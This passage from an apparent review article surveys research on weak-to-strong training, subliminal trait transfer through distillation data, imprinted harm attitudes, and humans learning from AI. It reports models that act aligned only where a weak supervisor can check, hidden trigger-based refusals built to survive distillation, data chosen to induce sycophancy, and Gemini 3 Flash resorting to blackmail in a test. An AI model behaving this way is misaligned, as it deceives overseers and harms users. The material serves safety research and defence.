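|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.7 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.9 | 54.8 |
| Student taught by the difference between these two | 23.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 48.8 | 61.5 |
| Student that imitates this model, on-policy | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| Student taught by what reinforcement learning changed | 51.8 | 60.9 |

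The first pair is the stricter test because both models are worse than the student and neither had extra training. The student still gained 6 points in mathematics, though nearly half of that gain came from one of the four competitions. In programming it gained about 1 point.

The second pair produced a much larger gain, but its "weak" model was weak only in the sense of being small. After reinforcement learning, this 4B model was far better at mathematics than the untrained student. It had also learned from problems with checkable answers, so the process did use true answers, though it took less compute than training the large model on them directly. Imitating the 4B model left the student slightly below it in both mathematics and programming. Copying the change that training had made to the 4B model put the student 3 points ahead of it in mathematics, but still slightly behind in programming.

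A developer can even build the pair from the student alone. *Weaken to Strengthen* (2026) damages a copy of the student by storing its weights less precisely or removing some of them, then trains the original to favour tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the damaged copy does. With no outside teacher, the method relies entirely on the damage shifting the copy away from good answers.

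### Weak models as critics

A weak model may be able to give useful criticism of an answer it could not have produced. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, a weak model criticise the answer, and the strong model revise it. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, a 14B model's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% with comments from a 3.8B model. On 60 competition problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, or two more problems, with comments from a model that solved only 40% itself.

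Some of this probably comes from having a second try. Where they could, Jin and colleagues also reused a comment that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. They counted a question as solved if any of 16 attempts was right. On IFEval, the model solved 77.8% of questions alone, 88.0% with these bad comments and 90.8% with ordinary ones. On difficult science questions, it solved 83.8% alone, 83.3% with bad comments and 90.4% with ordinary ones, so the bad comments did not help there. The study did not test the model revising its answers without any comment.

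The strong models were then trained to answer as they would after a helpful comment, but without seeing one. At best, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% on IFEval and from 38.2% to 42.7% on 121 science questions, though the science score had fallen back to 39.3% after ten rounds of training. Training kept only comments that led to a correct revision. Selecting those comments requires knowing the correct answers, so the weak critic was not the only source of supervision.

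Qwen3-8B solved 71.7% of the competition problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 with its thinking mode on. With the mode off, it solved about 24% before learning from the second pair of weak models and about 65% afterward. Much of that improvement may therefore be ability that the model already had with thinking on. This fits the original idea of weak-to-strong training, that the teacher brings out knowledge the learner already has rather than supplying it.

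### From small models to human supervisors

The experiments suggest that a capable model isn't necessarily limited to the ability of the people who label its training data, and that simple changes to training can make it less influenced by mistakes in the labels. But a performance gap remained, especially in reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train chatbots. Burns and colleagues therefore expect ordinary training on human ratings to work poorly for superhuman models unless it is improved.

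Whether the encouraging half of this carries over to people depends on how their mistakes differ from a small model's. Some differences favour people. Raters get tired, misread things and disagree with one another, so part of their error is random, and asking several raters reduces it. A small model may repeat the same mistake each time it labels a question.

Mistakes that people share are more worrying. Burns and colleagues note that a superhuman model will probably understand human behavior in detail, whereas their large models may never have learned to predict a small model's errors. In the misfit inequality, the student gains because it cannot express the teacher's errors, but a model trained on human writing can easily express human errors. If raters mistake an authoritative tone for accuracy, as Gudibande and colleagues' crowdworkers did, thousands of ratings will contain the same simple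 pattern of favoring that tone. A model could learn this pattern as early as it learns what is true, in which case early stopping would not prevent the error.

The strong models in the experiments also had help that a superhuman model would lack for abilities no human has. Their pretraining text came from people who could do the tasks well, so they had already been trained on human-level answers. Burns and colleagues suspect that this made the models' knowledge artificially easy to bring out.

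A more capable student might also behave differently depending on what its supervisor can check. Jin and colleagues cite work in which strong models did what a weak supervisor wanted on prompts the supervisor understood, but remained misaligned on prompts it did not. The theorems above don't cover this case because they all assume that the student only fits labels.

Finally, Burns and colleagues had the true labels and checked their students against them many times while developing their methods, although they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until later. If nobody could check a model's work, its developer couldn't calculate the PGR, find the right moment to stop training, or tell whether a misfit removes errors or knowledge.

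Researchers can include real human mistakes in the experiment by having non-experts supervise a model on a subject where experts know the answers. This is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. Burns and colleagues suggest a similar experiment using labels written by people at the level of third-grade pupils. Both would show whether a strong model copies the errors people make, but only on tasks that some people can already do.

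## Behaviour that passes on even when the answers are correct

Even a developer who could check every answer and discard the wrong ones would not control everything the student learns. Two teachers can word the same correct answer slightly differently, and the wording depends partly on the teacher's other tendencies. Since 2025, researchers have found that students can pick up these tendencies from text in which human readers see no sign of them.

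Cloud, Le and colleagues named the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), a paper that *Nature* published the next year under a different title. Their best-known experiment has four steps:

1. Instruct a language model to love an animal, such as cats, and to think about it all the time. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue thousands of lists of random numbers, and discard every reply that contains anything else.
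3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the lists, without the instruction.
4. Ask the copy what its favourite animal is.

The copy often names the teacher's animal far more than before training. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a model that originally named a cat in 8% of its answers. After training on 100,000 lists from a teacher that favoured cats, it named a cat in 42% of them.

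Lists from the same model without the instruction serve as a control. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) replaced a growing share of the teacher's lists with these neutral ones, and the student's new preference faded. Cloud and colleagues also asked language models to identify the animal from the lists, and the models failed even when given many lists. Shuffling the numbers within each reply eliminated the effect on the student.

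A student doesn't always pick up the teacher's attitude to a subject along with the subject itself. Amjith and colleagues also trained students on lists from a teacher that hated cats, and these students named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers. The attitude did carry over for the colour crimson, which students of a crimson-loving teacher named as their favourite in 65% of answers and students of a crimson-hating teacher in 3%.

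### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved that some transfer is to be expected when teacher and student start from the same weights. The argument is short if the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights, and suppose a small training step has moved the teacher to $\theta_0 + \varepsilon a$. The matrix $J$ describes how the outputs on the student's training prompts respond to small changes in the weights. On these prompts the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by $\varepsilon J a$, so the student's first training step is

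$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\varepsilon\,J^\top J a \qquad\text{and}\qquad a\cdot\Delta\theta = \eta\,\varepsilon\,\|Ja\|^2 \ge 0$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The student never moves against the teacher's direction. If $a$ was the step that made the teacher fonder of cats, then the student's step also makes it fonder of cats, or at worst leaves it unchanged to a first approximation. Nothing in the argument depends on what the prompts are about.

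A simple example is a model with two weights, $u$ and $v$, both starting at zero. Its output on number prompts is $u+v$, and its preference for cats is $u$. Training on cats raises the teacher's $u$ to 0.1, so its number output also rises to 0.1. A student that starts at zero and learns to match this number output by gradient descent changes both weights equally and ends at $u = v = 0.05$. The student then reproduces the teacher's numbers exactly and has half the teacher's preference for cats.

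Suppose a different model's number output is $u-v$ and its liking for cats is $v$. To raise its number output to 0.1, it moves to $u = 0.05$ and $v = -0.05$, which makes it like cats less. Training on the same numbers therefore moves the two models' liking for cats in opposite directions, which is why the experiment normally fails when teacher and student are different models.

The proof gives only the direction of one small step, so it doesn't show how large the effect is after thousands of steps. It also deals with teachers that acquired their preference through training, whereas most later experiments give the teacher its preference through an instruction.

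Hu and colleagues offer another argument that applies to instructed teachers. If we fix the model's weights and vary only its instruction, the forward KL between teacher and model is zero when the model has the teacher's instruction, so no other instruction can fit the lists better on average. The lists therefore contain enough information, in principle, to identify the teacher's instruction.

Hu and colleagues built a search method, SALVE, to recover the instruction. SALVE first adjusts 128 artificial tokens, placed where the instruction would go, until they make the lists as likely as possible. It then prompts the model to put these tokens into words and keeps the sentences that lower the loss most. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered instruction named the right animal. GPT-5.4-mini proposed instructions over many rounds, using examples and scores, but never found it.

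SALVE also recovered the animal from lists that hardly changed the student. With two Llama models, for example, ordinary training produced almost no new preference. The same lists did produce one when Hu and colleagues added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) in both training and testing. Whether a student inherits a trait evidently depends on how the developer trains it as well as on the data.

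### Disagreement about the cause

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed shift in a model's internal activations that pushes its behaviour in one direction. They compared the average shift that the teacher's instruction caused with the shift that training on the lists caused in the student. The two pointed in similar directions, while a student of an uninstructed teacher showed almost no such shift.

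Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote its lists prevented nearly all of the transfer. Replacing the student's activity along its own learned vector with the original model's removed more than half of the new behaviour. The vectors also predicted which of 16 animals would transfer. For four of them, neither adding the vector to an untrained model nor training it on the lists changed its answers.

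Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace the effect to the way researchers usually fine-tune the student. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a model's original weight matrix $W_0$ alone and learns a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the correction $BA$ can use, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B at several ranks on lists from a teacher that favoured wolves. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers.

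| Rank of the correction | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention a wolf | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and Blank and colleagues found the same in three models. It also depended on the system prompt. One student was trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with that prompt, but in 0.9% with a prompt that called it Qwen.

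Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, ask whether the numbers a teacher writes have any meaningful connection with the animal it prefers. A cat-loving model might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. If such associations carried the preference, random noise in the weights should weaken the transfer. If the connections are accidents of the particular weights, noise should create more of them, and these should also carry the preference as long as teacher and student have the same noise. Adding identical noise to teacher and student strengthened the transfer by a factor of 1.9 in a Gemma model and 1.3 in a Llama model. This favours accidental connections, though Hadley and Gultepe tried only one form of the test.

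Hadley and Gultepe also contradict Blank and colleagues on steering vectors. When the teacher's preference came from a steering vector, the student learned that vector, but when it came from an instruction, Hadley and Gultepe found no such vector in the student. Part of the conflict may come from how the two groups derived their vectors for comparison. Hadley and Gultepe used requests for information about each animal, whereas Blank and colleagues used the teacher's actual instruction. But this difference less easily explains why Hadley and Gultepe could not reliably pass on the preference by training a steering vector directly on an instructed teacher's lists.

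Some results depend on details that nobody has identified. Hadley and Gultepe's students, trained on lists from instructed teachers, chose the target animal almost every time. With the same 8B Llama model, Nief and colleagues saw no effect and Hu and colleagues saw very little. The experiments differed in several ways, including the number of lists.

The word "artifact" is also too strong if it means that the effect needs LoRA. Hu and colleagues produced the effect by training only the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into numbers at a model's input. Cloud and colleagues produced it in small image classifiers and found it most reliably in OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning method is secret. Many commercial fine-tuning services do use LoRA, so a LoRA artifact could still reach users. The three explanations are partly compatible. Accidental connections between numbers and animals could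 carry a steering vector, and LoRA could make that vector easier to learn.

### Transfer between different models

Number lists seldom carry a preference from one model to another, but other data can. Hu and colleagues used only existing text. They had a small OLMo model score 740,000 pairs of answers, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, and kept the 25,000 pairs for which telling the model to be extremely sycophantic most increased its preference for the chosen answer. Four unrelated models trained on these pairs all became more sycophantic, although the pairs appear to have nothing to do with sycophancy.

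Quirks of one model's weights can't easily explain this, since the other models don't share them. The selected answers probably have faint associations with the trait that any language model can pick up. The same may be true of ordinary worked solutions, where a teacher has many more choices of wording than in a list of numbers.

### Imprinting through correct science answers

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested whether correct answers to science questions can pass on an attitude to human harm. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B by training it on the same 22 unfinished sentences, with opposite endings for each version. One sentence describes a change with a 2% chance of injury. The harm-avoiding version learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting version learned to treat 2% as low enough. During this training, they pushed the model's activations towards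 the opposite ending, so that the model had to learn to resist the push.

ManagerBench measured the attitude by having a model run an operation and choose between meeting its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The unmodified Qwen3 avoided the harm in 50.6% of cases, the harm-accepting version in 24.9% and the harm-avoiding version in 56.3%. General knowledge and refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

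All versions then answered the same science and engineering questions, showing their steps. Tang and Yen kept a question only if every version had answered it correctly at least once, and trained each student on one version's correct answers. The material contained no harmful requests and no refusals. Two of the students, Ministral-8B and Granite-4.1-8B, came from other developers, and a third, Qwen2.5-7B, was an older model from the teacher's developer.

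| Cases in which the student avoided harm | Qwen2.5-7B | Ministral-8B | Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.3% | 14.0% | 24.1% |
| Taught by harm-accepting Qwen3 | 31.0% | 18.9% | 28.0% |
| Taught by unmodified Qwen3 | 45.6% | 25.0% | 44.7% |
| Taught by harm-avoiding Qwen3 | 58.7% | 34.2% | 51.5% |
| Gap between the two modified teachers' students, in points | 27.7 | 15.2 | 23.5 |
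| The same gap with teachers made from Mistral-Small, in points | 13.6 | 6.0 | 0.3 |

Tang and Yen trained the Qwen2.5 and Granite students twice more with other random seeds. For each student, the gap in the table was the largest of the three runs, and the average gaps were 23.2 and 19.6 points respectively. Since the teachers were 31.4 points apart, the students took on roughly three quarters and three fifths of the difference. That is close to the share of the accuracy gap closed by the students in Zhang and colleagues' medical study, even though none of the science questions were about harm.

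Most of this effect is visible only if we compare students of different teachers, rather than the same student before and after training. No student of the harm-accepting Qwen3 avoided harm significantly less than it had before training, and Ministral avoided it more. Learning from any version of Qwen3 tended to make these students more careful, but the harm-accepting version did so less.

Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests would not have detected it either, because they showed no consistent difference between the students of the different teachers. Some of the extra caution was indiscriminate. Qwen2.5 became less willing to accept damage to cheap property when no person was at risk. It chose the practical option in 93.5% of such cases before learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and in 85.4% afterwards.

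The effect doesn't always occur. The Mistral-Small teachers differed by 26.8 points, not much less than the Qwen3 teachers did, but their Granite students barely differed, and Tang and Yen don't know why. All three Granite students, including one taught by the unmodified Mistral-Small, avoided harm in 30% to 31% of cases.

### The tokens on which the teachers diverge

To find what carried the attitude, Tang and Yen gave both modified versions of Qwen3 the same unfinished answer and compared each version's most likely next token. They call a token in the answer a divergence token if the version that wrote the answer predicts it and the other version predicts a different one. Schrodi and colleagues had earlier found that such tokens carry most of the effect in number lists.

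Only about 2% of positions in the science answers were divergence tokens. Most of the frequent ones were words like "the" and "how", punctuation or formatting, and none of the forty most frequent was related to harm. A list of forbidden words wouldn't catch them, because whether a word is a divergence token depends on where it appears. "How" was one in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting version's answers, but never in the other version's.

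Tang and Yen then trained new students on the same answers but left the divergence tokens out of the loss. As a control, they left out the same number of other tokens at random.

| Gap in harm avoidance, in points | Qwen2.5-7B | Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Training on all tokens | 27.7 | 23.5 |
| Without randomly chosen tokens | 27.1 | 26.1 |
| Without the divergence tokens | 19.6 | 9.5 |

Compared with random removal, the gap shrank by 28% for Qwen2.5 and 64% for Granite, with no significant loss of accuracy on science questions. The evidence is weaker for Qwen2.5 because its gap fell by only about 8 points, and changing just the random seed had moved it by as much as 9.

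The practical drawback of this remedy is that finding the tokens requires two versions of the teacher with opposite attitudes. A developer who has one teacher and doesn't suspect anything in particular has nothing to compare it with. Much of the gap also remained, so the attitude must depend on other tokens too.

Having another model rewrite the answers didn't remove the attitude either. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the harm-avoiding teacher's student was still the more careful one, although in one combination the gap was under 4 points. The rewriter could also add its own influence. The unmodified Qwen3's original answers made the Qwen2.5 student about 10 points more likely to avoid harm than before training, but Ministral's rewrites of those answers made it 14.5 points less likely.

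The attitude passed on even when the students wrote all the training text themselves. Tang and Yen had Qwen2.5 and Granite answer 6,943 of the questions and used the teachers only to grade the tokens with reverse KL. Averaged over three runs, the harm-avoiding teacher's students avoided harm more often, by 7.4 points for Qwen2.5 and 9.1 for Granite. Li and colleagues found in *ErrOPD* that reverse KL is slow to pass on behaviour that a student almost never shows, but Tang and Yen's students already made both kinds of choice regularly.

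### Where Gemini's traits come from

Tang and Yen built their teachers to disagree. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied traits that had appeared in a commercial model without anyone wanting them. In a June 2026 study, they looked at three habits of Gemini 3 Flash:

- It expresses distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong.
- It doubts that the current year is really 2026.
- It resorts to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

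The team trained four copies of the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, on the same 10,000 prompts from the training set of Olmo, an open model. One copy learned from the original answers in the Olmo set, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The other three each learned from new answers by a different model: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1.

How often a student doubted the date or blackmailed depended on its teacher. Both behaviours persisted in the student that learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro and largely vanished in the one that learned from the Olmo answers. With Kimi and GLM, too, the students' scores rose and fell with their teachers'. However, students doubted the date less than their teachers did and blackmailed more. Distress, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed and depended little on which model had answered them, so it probably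 comes from something specific to Gemini's own training prompts.

Shared starting weights can't explain this, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different ones. The student also doesn't seem to have picked up a Gemini identity and a whole character along with it, because the three traits would then have moved together.

The most useful result concerns filtering. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had at least one answer, from Gemini or the Olmo set, that mentioned a date, and 540 had one that involved role-play. The team treated these prompts in two ways while keeping Gemini's answers to all the others:

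| | Doubt about the date (734 prompts) | Blackmail (540 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the prompts | almost no change | almost no change |
| Replace Gemini's answers with Olmo's | trait disappears | trait disappears |

Conversely, using Gemini's answers for only these prompts and Olmo's for all the others was enough to bring the trait back. For blackmail, even fewer prompts were enough. Using Gemini's answers to 89 prompts involving refusals, under 1% of the total, increased it.

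A plausible reason is that dropping a prompt leaves the student with no example of how to answer it. If thousands of its other examples come from Gemini, it will tend to answer as Gemini would. A replacement answer shows it what to do instead. The team isn't sure whether the student infers a general character from the remaining answers or picks up milder versions of the trait that the filter missed.

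The link between role-play and blackmail would have been hard to guess, and the team found it only after trying several groups of prompts. A developer who removed only the answers that mention blackmail would have left the role-play in place. The comparison with Olmo is harder to interpret for blackmail than for dates. Olmo rarely detects the opportunity to blackmail anyone, so its low score may reflect limited ability more than a disposition against blackmail.

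### Hidden behaviours that text does not pass on

Some traits transfer much less easily through distillation. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) gave teachers one of two hidden properties. Some had trained on benchmark questions, and others had learned to refuse requests when a particular signal appeared in the prompt and behave normally otherwise.

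Students that learned from the teachers' text hardly picked up the conditional refusals, even though the teachers almost always refused when the signal was present. Students that learned from the teachers' full probabilities on ordinary prompts often did inherit them. Without the signal, the tokens a teacher chooses look like any other model's, but its full probabilities can reveal more of a hidden rule.

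Benchmark knowledge passed through both channels. One student, Qwen3-0.6B, initially scored 50.0% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Its score rose to 56.3% after training on number lists from a teacher that had studied the benchmark's practice questions, but fell to 47.4% after training on lists from an ordinary teacher. This is surprising because the student was smaller than its teacher, so the two can't have had the same starting weights. The student may have learned something simpler than science, such as how to handle questions in that format.

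On GPQA, a harder science test, the same comparison gave 29.8% and 28.3%. The version used has 198 questions, so the difference is three answers. The ARC result is therefore the better evidence that number lists carried anything useful.

Mansurov and colleagues suggest that a trait passes on more easily when it affects the teacher's output everywhere. An attitude to harm or a body of knowledge slightly changes the probabilities of many ordinary words, but a conditional rule can leave ordinary text unchanged. This only partly protects the student, because hidden behaviours can be designed specifically to survive distillation, as in earlier work the researchers cite.

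### Testing students and choosing remedies

The most informative test is to train two copies of the same student on the same questions, each with answers from a different teacher, and then compare how the copies behave. Comparing accuracy isn't enough, because students of the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers scored about the same on science. The test needs to include situations like those the student will face in use. If the student will act as an agent, these include choices between achieving a goal and keeping someone safe.

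By the earlier formula for comparing two students, 400 scenarios would be enough to detect a 6-point gap if, in 30% of them, one student avoids harm and the other doesn't. But changing only the random seed sometimes shifted the results of Tang and Yen's students by 4 to 9 points, so a 6-point gap means little until the developer has trained each student more than once.

A test can also miss a learned trait if it uses the wrong system prompt, as it would have with the student in Nief and colleagues' study that preferred wolves. A developer should test the student under the prompt used in training and under every prompt that customers will use.

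One can also inspect the data before training. SALVE found the animal whenever a mixture of biased and neutral lists still changed the student's behaviour, and it usually recovered a recognisable description of sycophancy or malice from the selected preference pairs. It was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector instead of an instruction. Hadley and Gultepe looked for traces in the gradients that the data produce. They found some for steered teachers, but only because they already knew which animals to look for, and they found none for instructed teachers.

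For nearly every student, Amjith and colleagues could identify the trait from how training had changed the student's weights. They translated those changes into the words that the changes made more likely. All of their students had learned from number lists, so the method might work less well on a student that has also learned a lot of science.

If a test reveals an unwanted trait, the best remedy is to change the teacher's answers. Tang and Yen replaced some of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the unmodified Qwen3's answers to the same questions. With half of them replaced, Qwen2.5 avoided harm in 47.4% of cases, about the same as a student taught only by the unmodified model. Granite needed three quarters of them replaced. Accuracy on science questions didn't change significantly. Together with the Gemini results, this makes a good case for having a second teacher answer the relevant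 prompts, or a large random share of all prompts when nobody knows which ones are relevant. The second teacher needs testing as well, since its traits can pass on in the same way.

Repairing the student afterwards worked less well. Tang and Yen used preference training, in which the student learns to favour the safer of two answers. This raised harm avoidance in the harm-accepting teacher's students from 31.0% to 39.3% for Qwen2.5 and from 28.0% to 65.5% for Granite. The unmodified teacher's students were still ahead by 12.8 and 7.0 points after the same training. Ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 responses from a safety collection reduced harm avoidance to about 4% in both of the harm-accepting teacher's students, lowered their science scores and made them comply with more harmful requests.

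Conditional behaviour needs a different precaution, because neither the answers nor an ordinary test will show it when the condition is absent. A developer who doesn't trust a teacher's origins can train on its text alone, without its full probabilities. This loses the extra information that makes soft labels useful, but in Mansurov and colleagues' experiments it kept out nearly all of the hidden refusals.

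## People learning from stronger AI systems

People decide for themselves which of a teacher's answers to read, believe and remember, so a developer cannot set how often they follow the teacher by choosing a training loss. They may also see only a few dozen examples, where a model would see thousands.

A person can do better work while using a stronger AI, do better work after they stop using it, or get better at telling when it is wrong. Experiments often find that people do better work with the AI. Outside board games, results are mixed on whether they do better afterwards without it, and there is hardly any evidence yet that people learn to tell when a stronger teacher is wrong.

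### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for ideas that people lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

They started from positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The program chooses moves by searching through possible continuations, so they could compare the line it chose with lines it rejected. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's internal activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z_t^-$ the same for a rejected line. A candidate concept is a vector $v$ for which

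$$v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \quad\text{at every step } t$$

The inequality is reversed for ideas that consist of preventing something. The method also favours vectors with few nonzero entries, so that each describes a single idea.

Most candidate concepts were useless for teaching. Schut and colleagues tried each one on an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in the concept's positions. They trained this student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of those positions, then tested it on the rest. They kept a concept only if its positions taught the student more than random positions from AlphaZero's games did, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second screen removed 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games described them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both screens.

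Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, but no explanation in words, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Before | After, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
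| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop directly to a certain square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop forward to provoke a pawn move that left a weakness near the enemy king, then retreated to that square. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing it. The same player went from solving none of four puzzles on that concept to solving two of four. Another player solved a puzzle about giving up material for space, but later rejected AlphaZero's move in a similar position because the opponent could stay ahead in material.

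A rise from 13 to 24 would be unlikely by chance alone. But the first grandmaster accounts for almost half of the increase, and the other three together went from 13 to 19 out of 40, which could easily be chance.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem than the small sample. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned that the answers tended to be quiet, unexpected moves. Schut and colleagues used random positions as a control for their student network, but no grandmasters studied random positions for comparison. The researchers also counted only AlphaZero's own move as correct. Some players mentioned that move in their notes and then chose another, so the scores may understate what the players understood.

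The experiment makes it plausible that top players can learn a program's ideas from a dozen examples. It can't show how much of their improvement came from the concepts, whether the improvement lasted, or whether it helped them win games.

### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

Much stronger evidence comes from the board game Go. The program AlphaGo beat a former world champion in March 2016, and players could soon study with similar programs. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves played by professionals between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game.

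They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to score every move:

$$\text{quality} = 100 - (\text{win rate after KataGo's move} - \text{win rate after the player's move})$$

If KataGo's choice would win 52% of the time and the player's 49%, the player's move has a quality of 97. A game's novelty score is 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence nobody had played before. If that was move 10, the game scores 50.

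Move quality had hardly changed in 66 years, but it rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. The table shows average move quality in percentage points of win rate, relative to ordinary moves before the programs arrived. The figures come from Shin and colleagues' regression, which controls for differences between players and stages of the game.

| | Before | After |
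|---|---|---|
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Players' new moves improved by 1.1 points and their other moves by 0.6. The new moves had been clearly worse than the others and became almost as good. However, each game has only one first new move, so most of the total improvement was in the other moves. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

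They also tested whether players had merely memorised the programs' moves:

- About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, yet moves 21 to 50 also improved.
- Players answered better immediately after an opponent departed from KataGo's choices, when a memorised sequence would no longer help.
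- Novelty also rose among moves that KataGo would not have chosen.
- Adding 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, as if they had come before 2016, hardly changed the rise in novelty.

Copying whole sequences cannot fully explain these results. The results are weaker evidence against players memorising smaller patterns, which they could learn for one corner of the board and use in a new position. A move that KataGo ranks second may also be another program's first choice. Still, knowing when a memorised pattern fits is a skill, and professionals have to use it in games where no program helps them.

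There is no control group here either, since every professional could study with the programs. But a sudden rise after six flat decades is hard to attribute to anything else. Go players also had advantages most learners lack. They were already experts, they could try any alternative move and see the program's reply, and the program was nearly always better than they were.

### A GPT-4 tutor in Turkish classrooms

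In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested a less reliable AI teacher on less experienced learners. Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a human teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised, then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

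The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their books and notes. Others could also use GPT Base, an ordinary chat window with the language model GPT-4. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. The instructions also included the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers.

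| Estimated average score | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but had no detectable effect on exam scores. Students who used GPT Base didn't think they had done worse on the exam, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better.

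Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it was right only 51% of the time. But its mistakes explain little of the harm to exam scores. On a problem it always solved correctly, the estimated effect was a gain of 36 points in practice and a loss of about 4 points on the matching exam problem, though that loss is too small to distinguish from zero. When its reasoning was always wrong, the practice gain disappeared, but the estimated exam loss grew only to about 6 points.

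So the students copied answers but learned little from them, whether the answers were right or wrong. Their most common message was "What is the answer?" Practice scores counted towards their grades, which gave them a reason to ask. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but a more accurate tutor wouldn't solve this problem and would make copying more tempting.

### Explanations, answers and hints

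Later experiments show that ordinary chatbots don't always have this effect. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford updated a review of AI in education. Out of 1,686 papers, they found 52 that could show cause and effect, 42 of them about tools for students. They conclude that AI is more likely to help people learn when it explains material than when it does the work for them, although neither use helps consistently.

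In one experiment in the review, by Contractor and Reyes, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without AI. The students who had used AI knew more about the topic immediately afterwards and a week later, when they no longer had AI. Those who had mostly used it to draft their essays wrote better ones at the time, but lost that advantage when they wrote without AI. The students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may also have been more motivated.

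Records from an American mathematics platform are consistent with this. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on practice problems that they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs. They then did worse in supervised tests on the kind they could paste during practice.

There is mixed evidence for the obvious remedy, a tutor that withholds answers. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, 199 college students learned more when the AI immediately gave them the answer with an explanation than when it began with encouragement and hints. Turkish students did better with hints than with GPT Base, but their hints also drew on teachers' solutions. Walker and colleagues therefore suggest that the content of the help may matter more than whether the tool withholds the answer. This would fit the results for models, which usually learn more from worked steps than from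 bare answers.

A tutor can also ask questions instead of giving hints. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), an AI tutor that guided people to correct their own mistakes improved their results on new questions similar to the practice material. Among the 99 people who had this tutor, those who corrected more of their mistakes generally did better. This is only a correlation, and the people who corrected more may have understood more to begin with.

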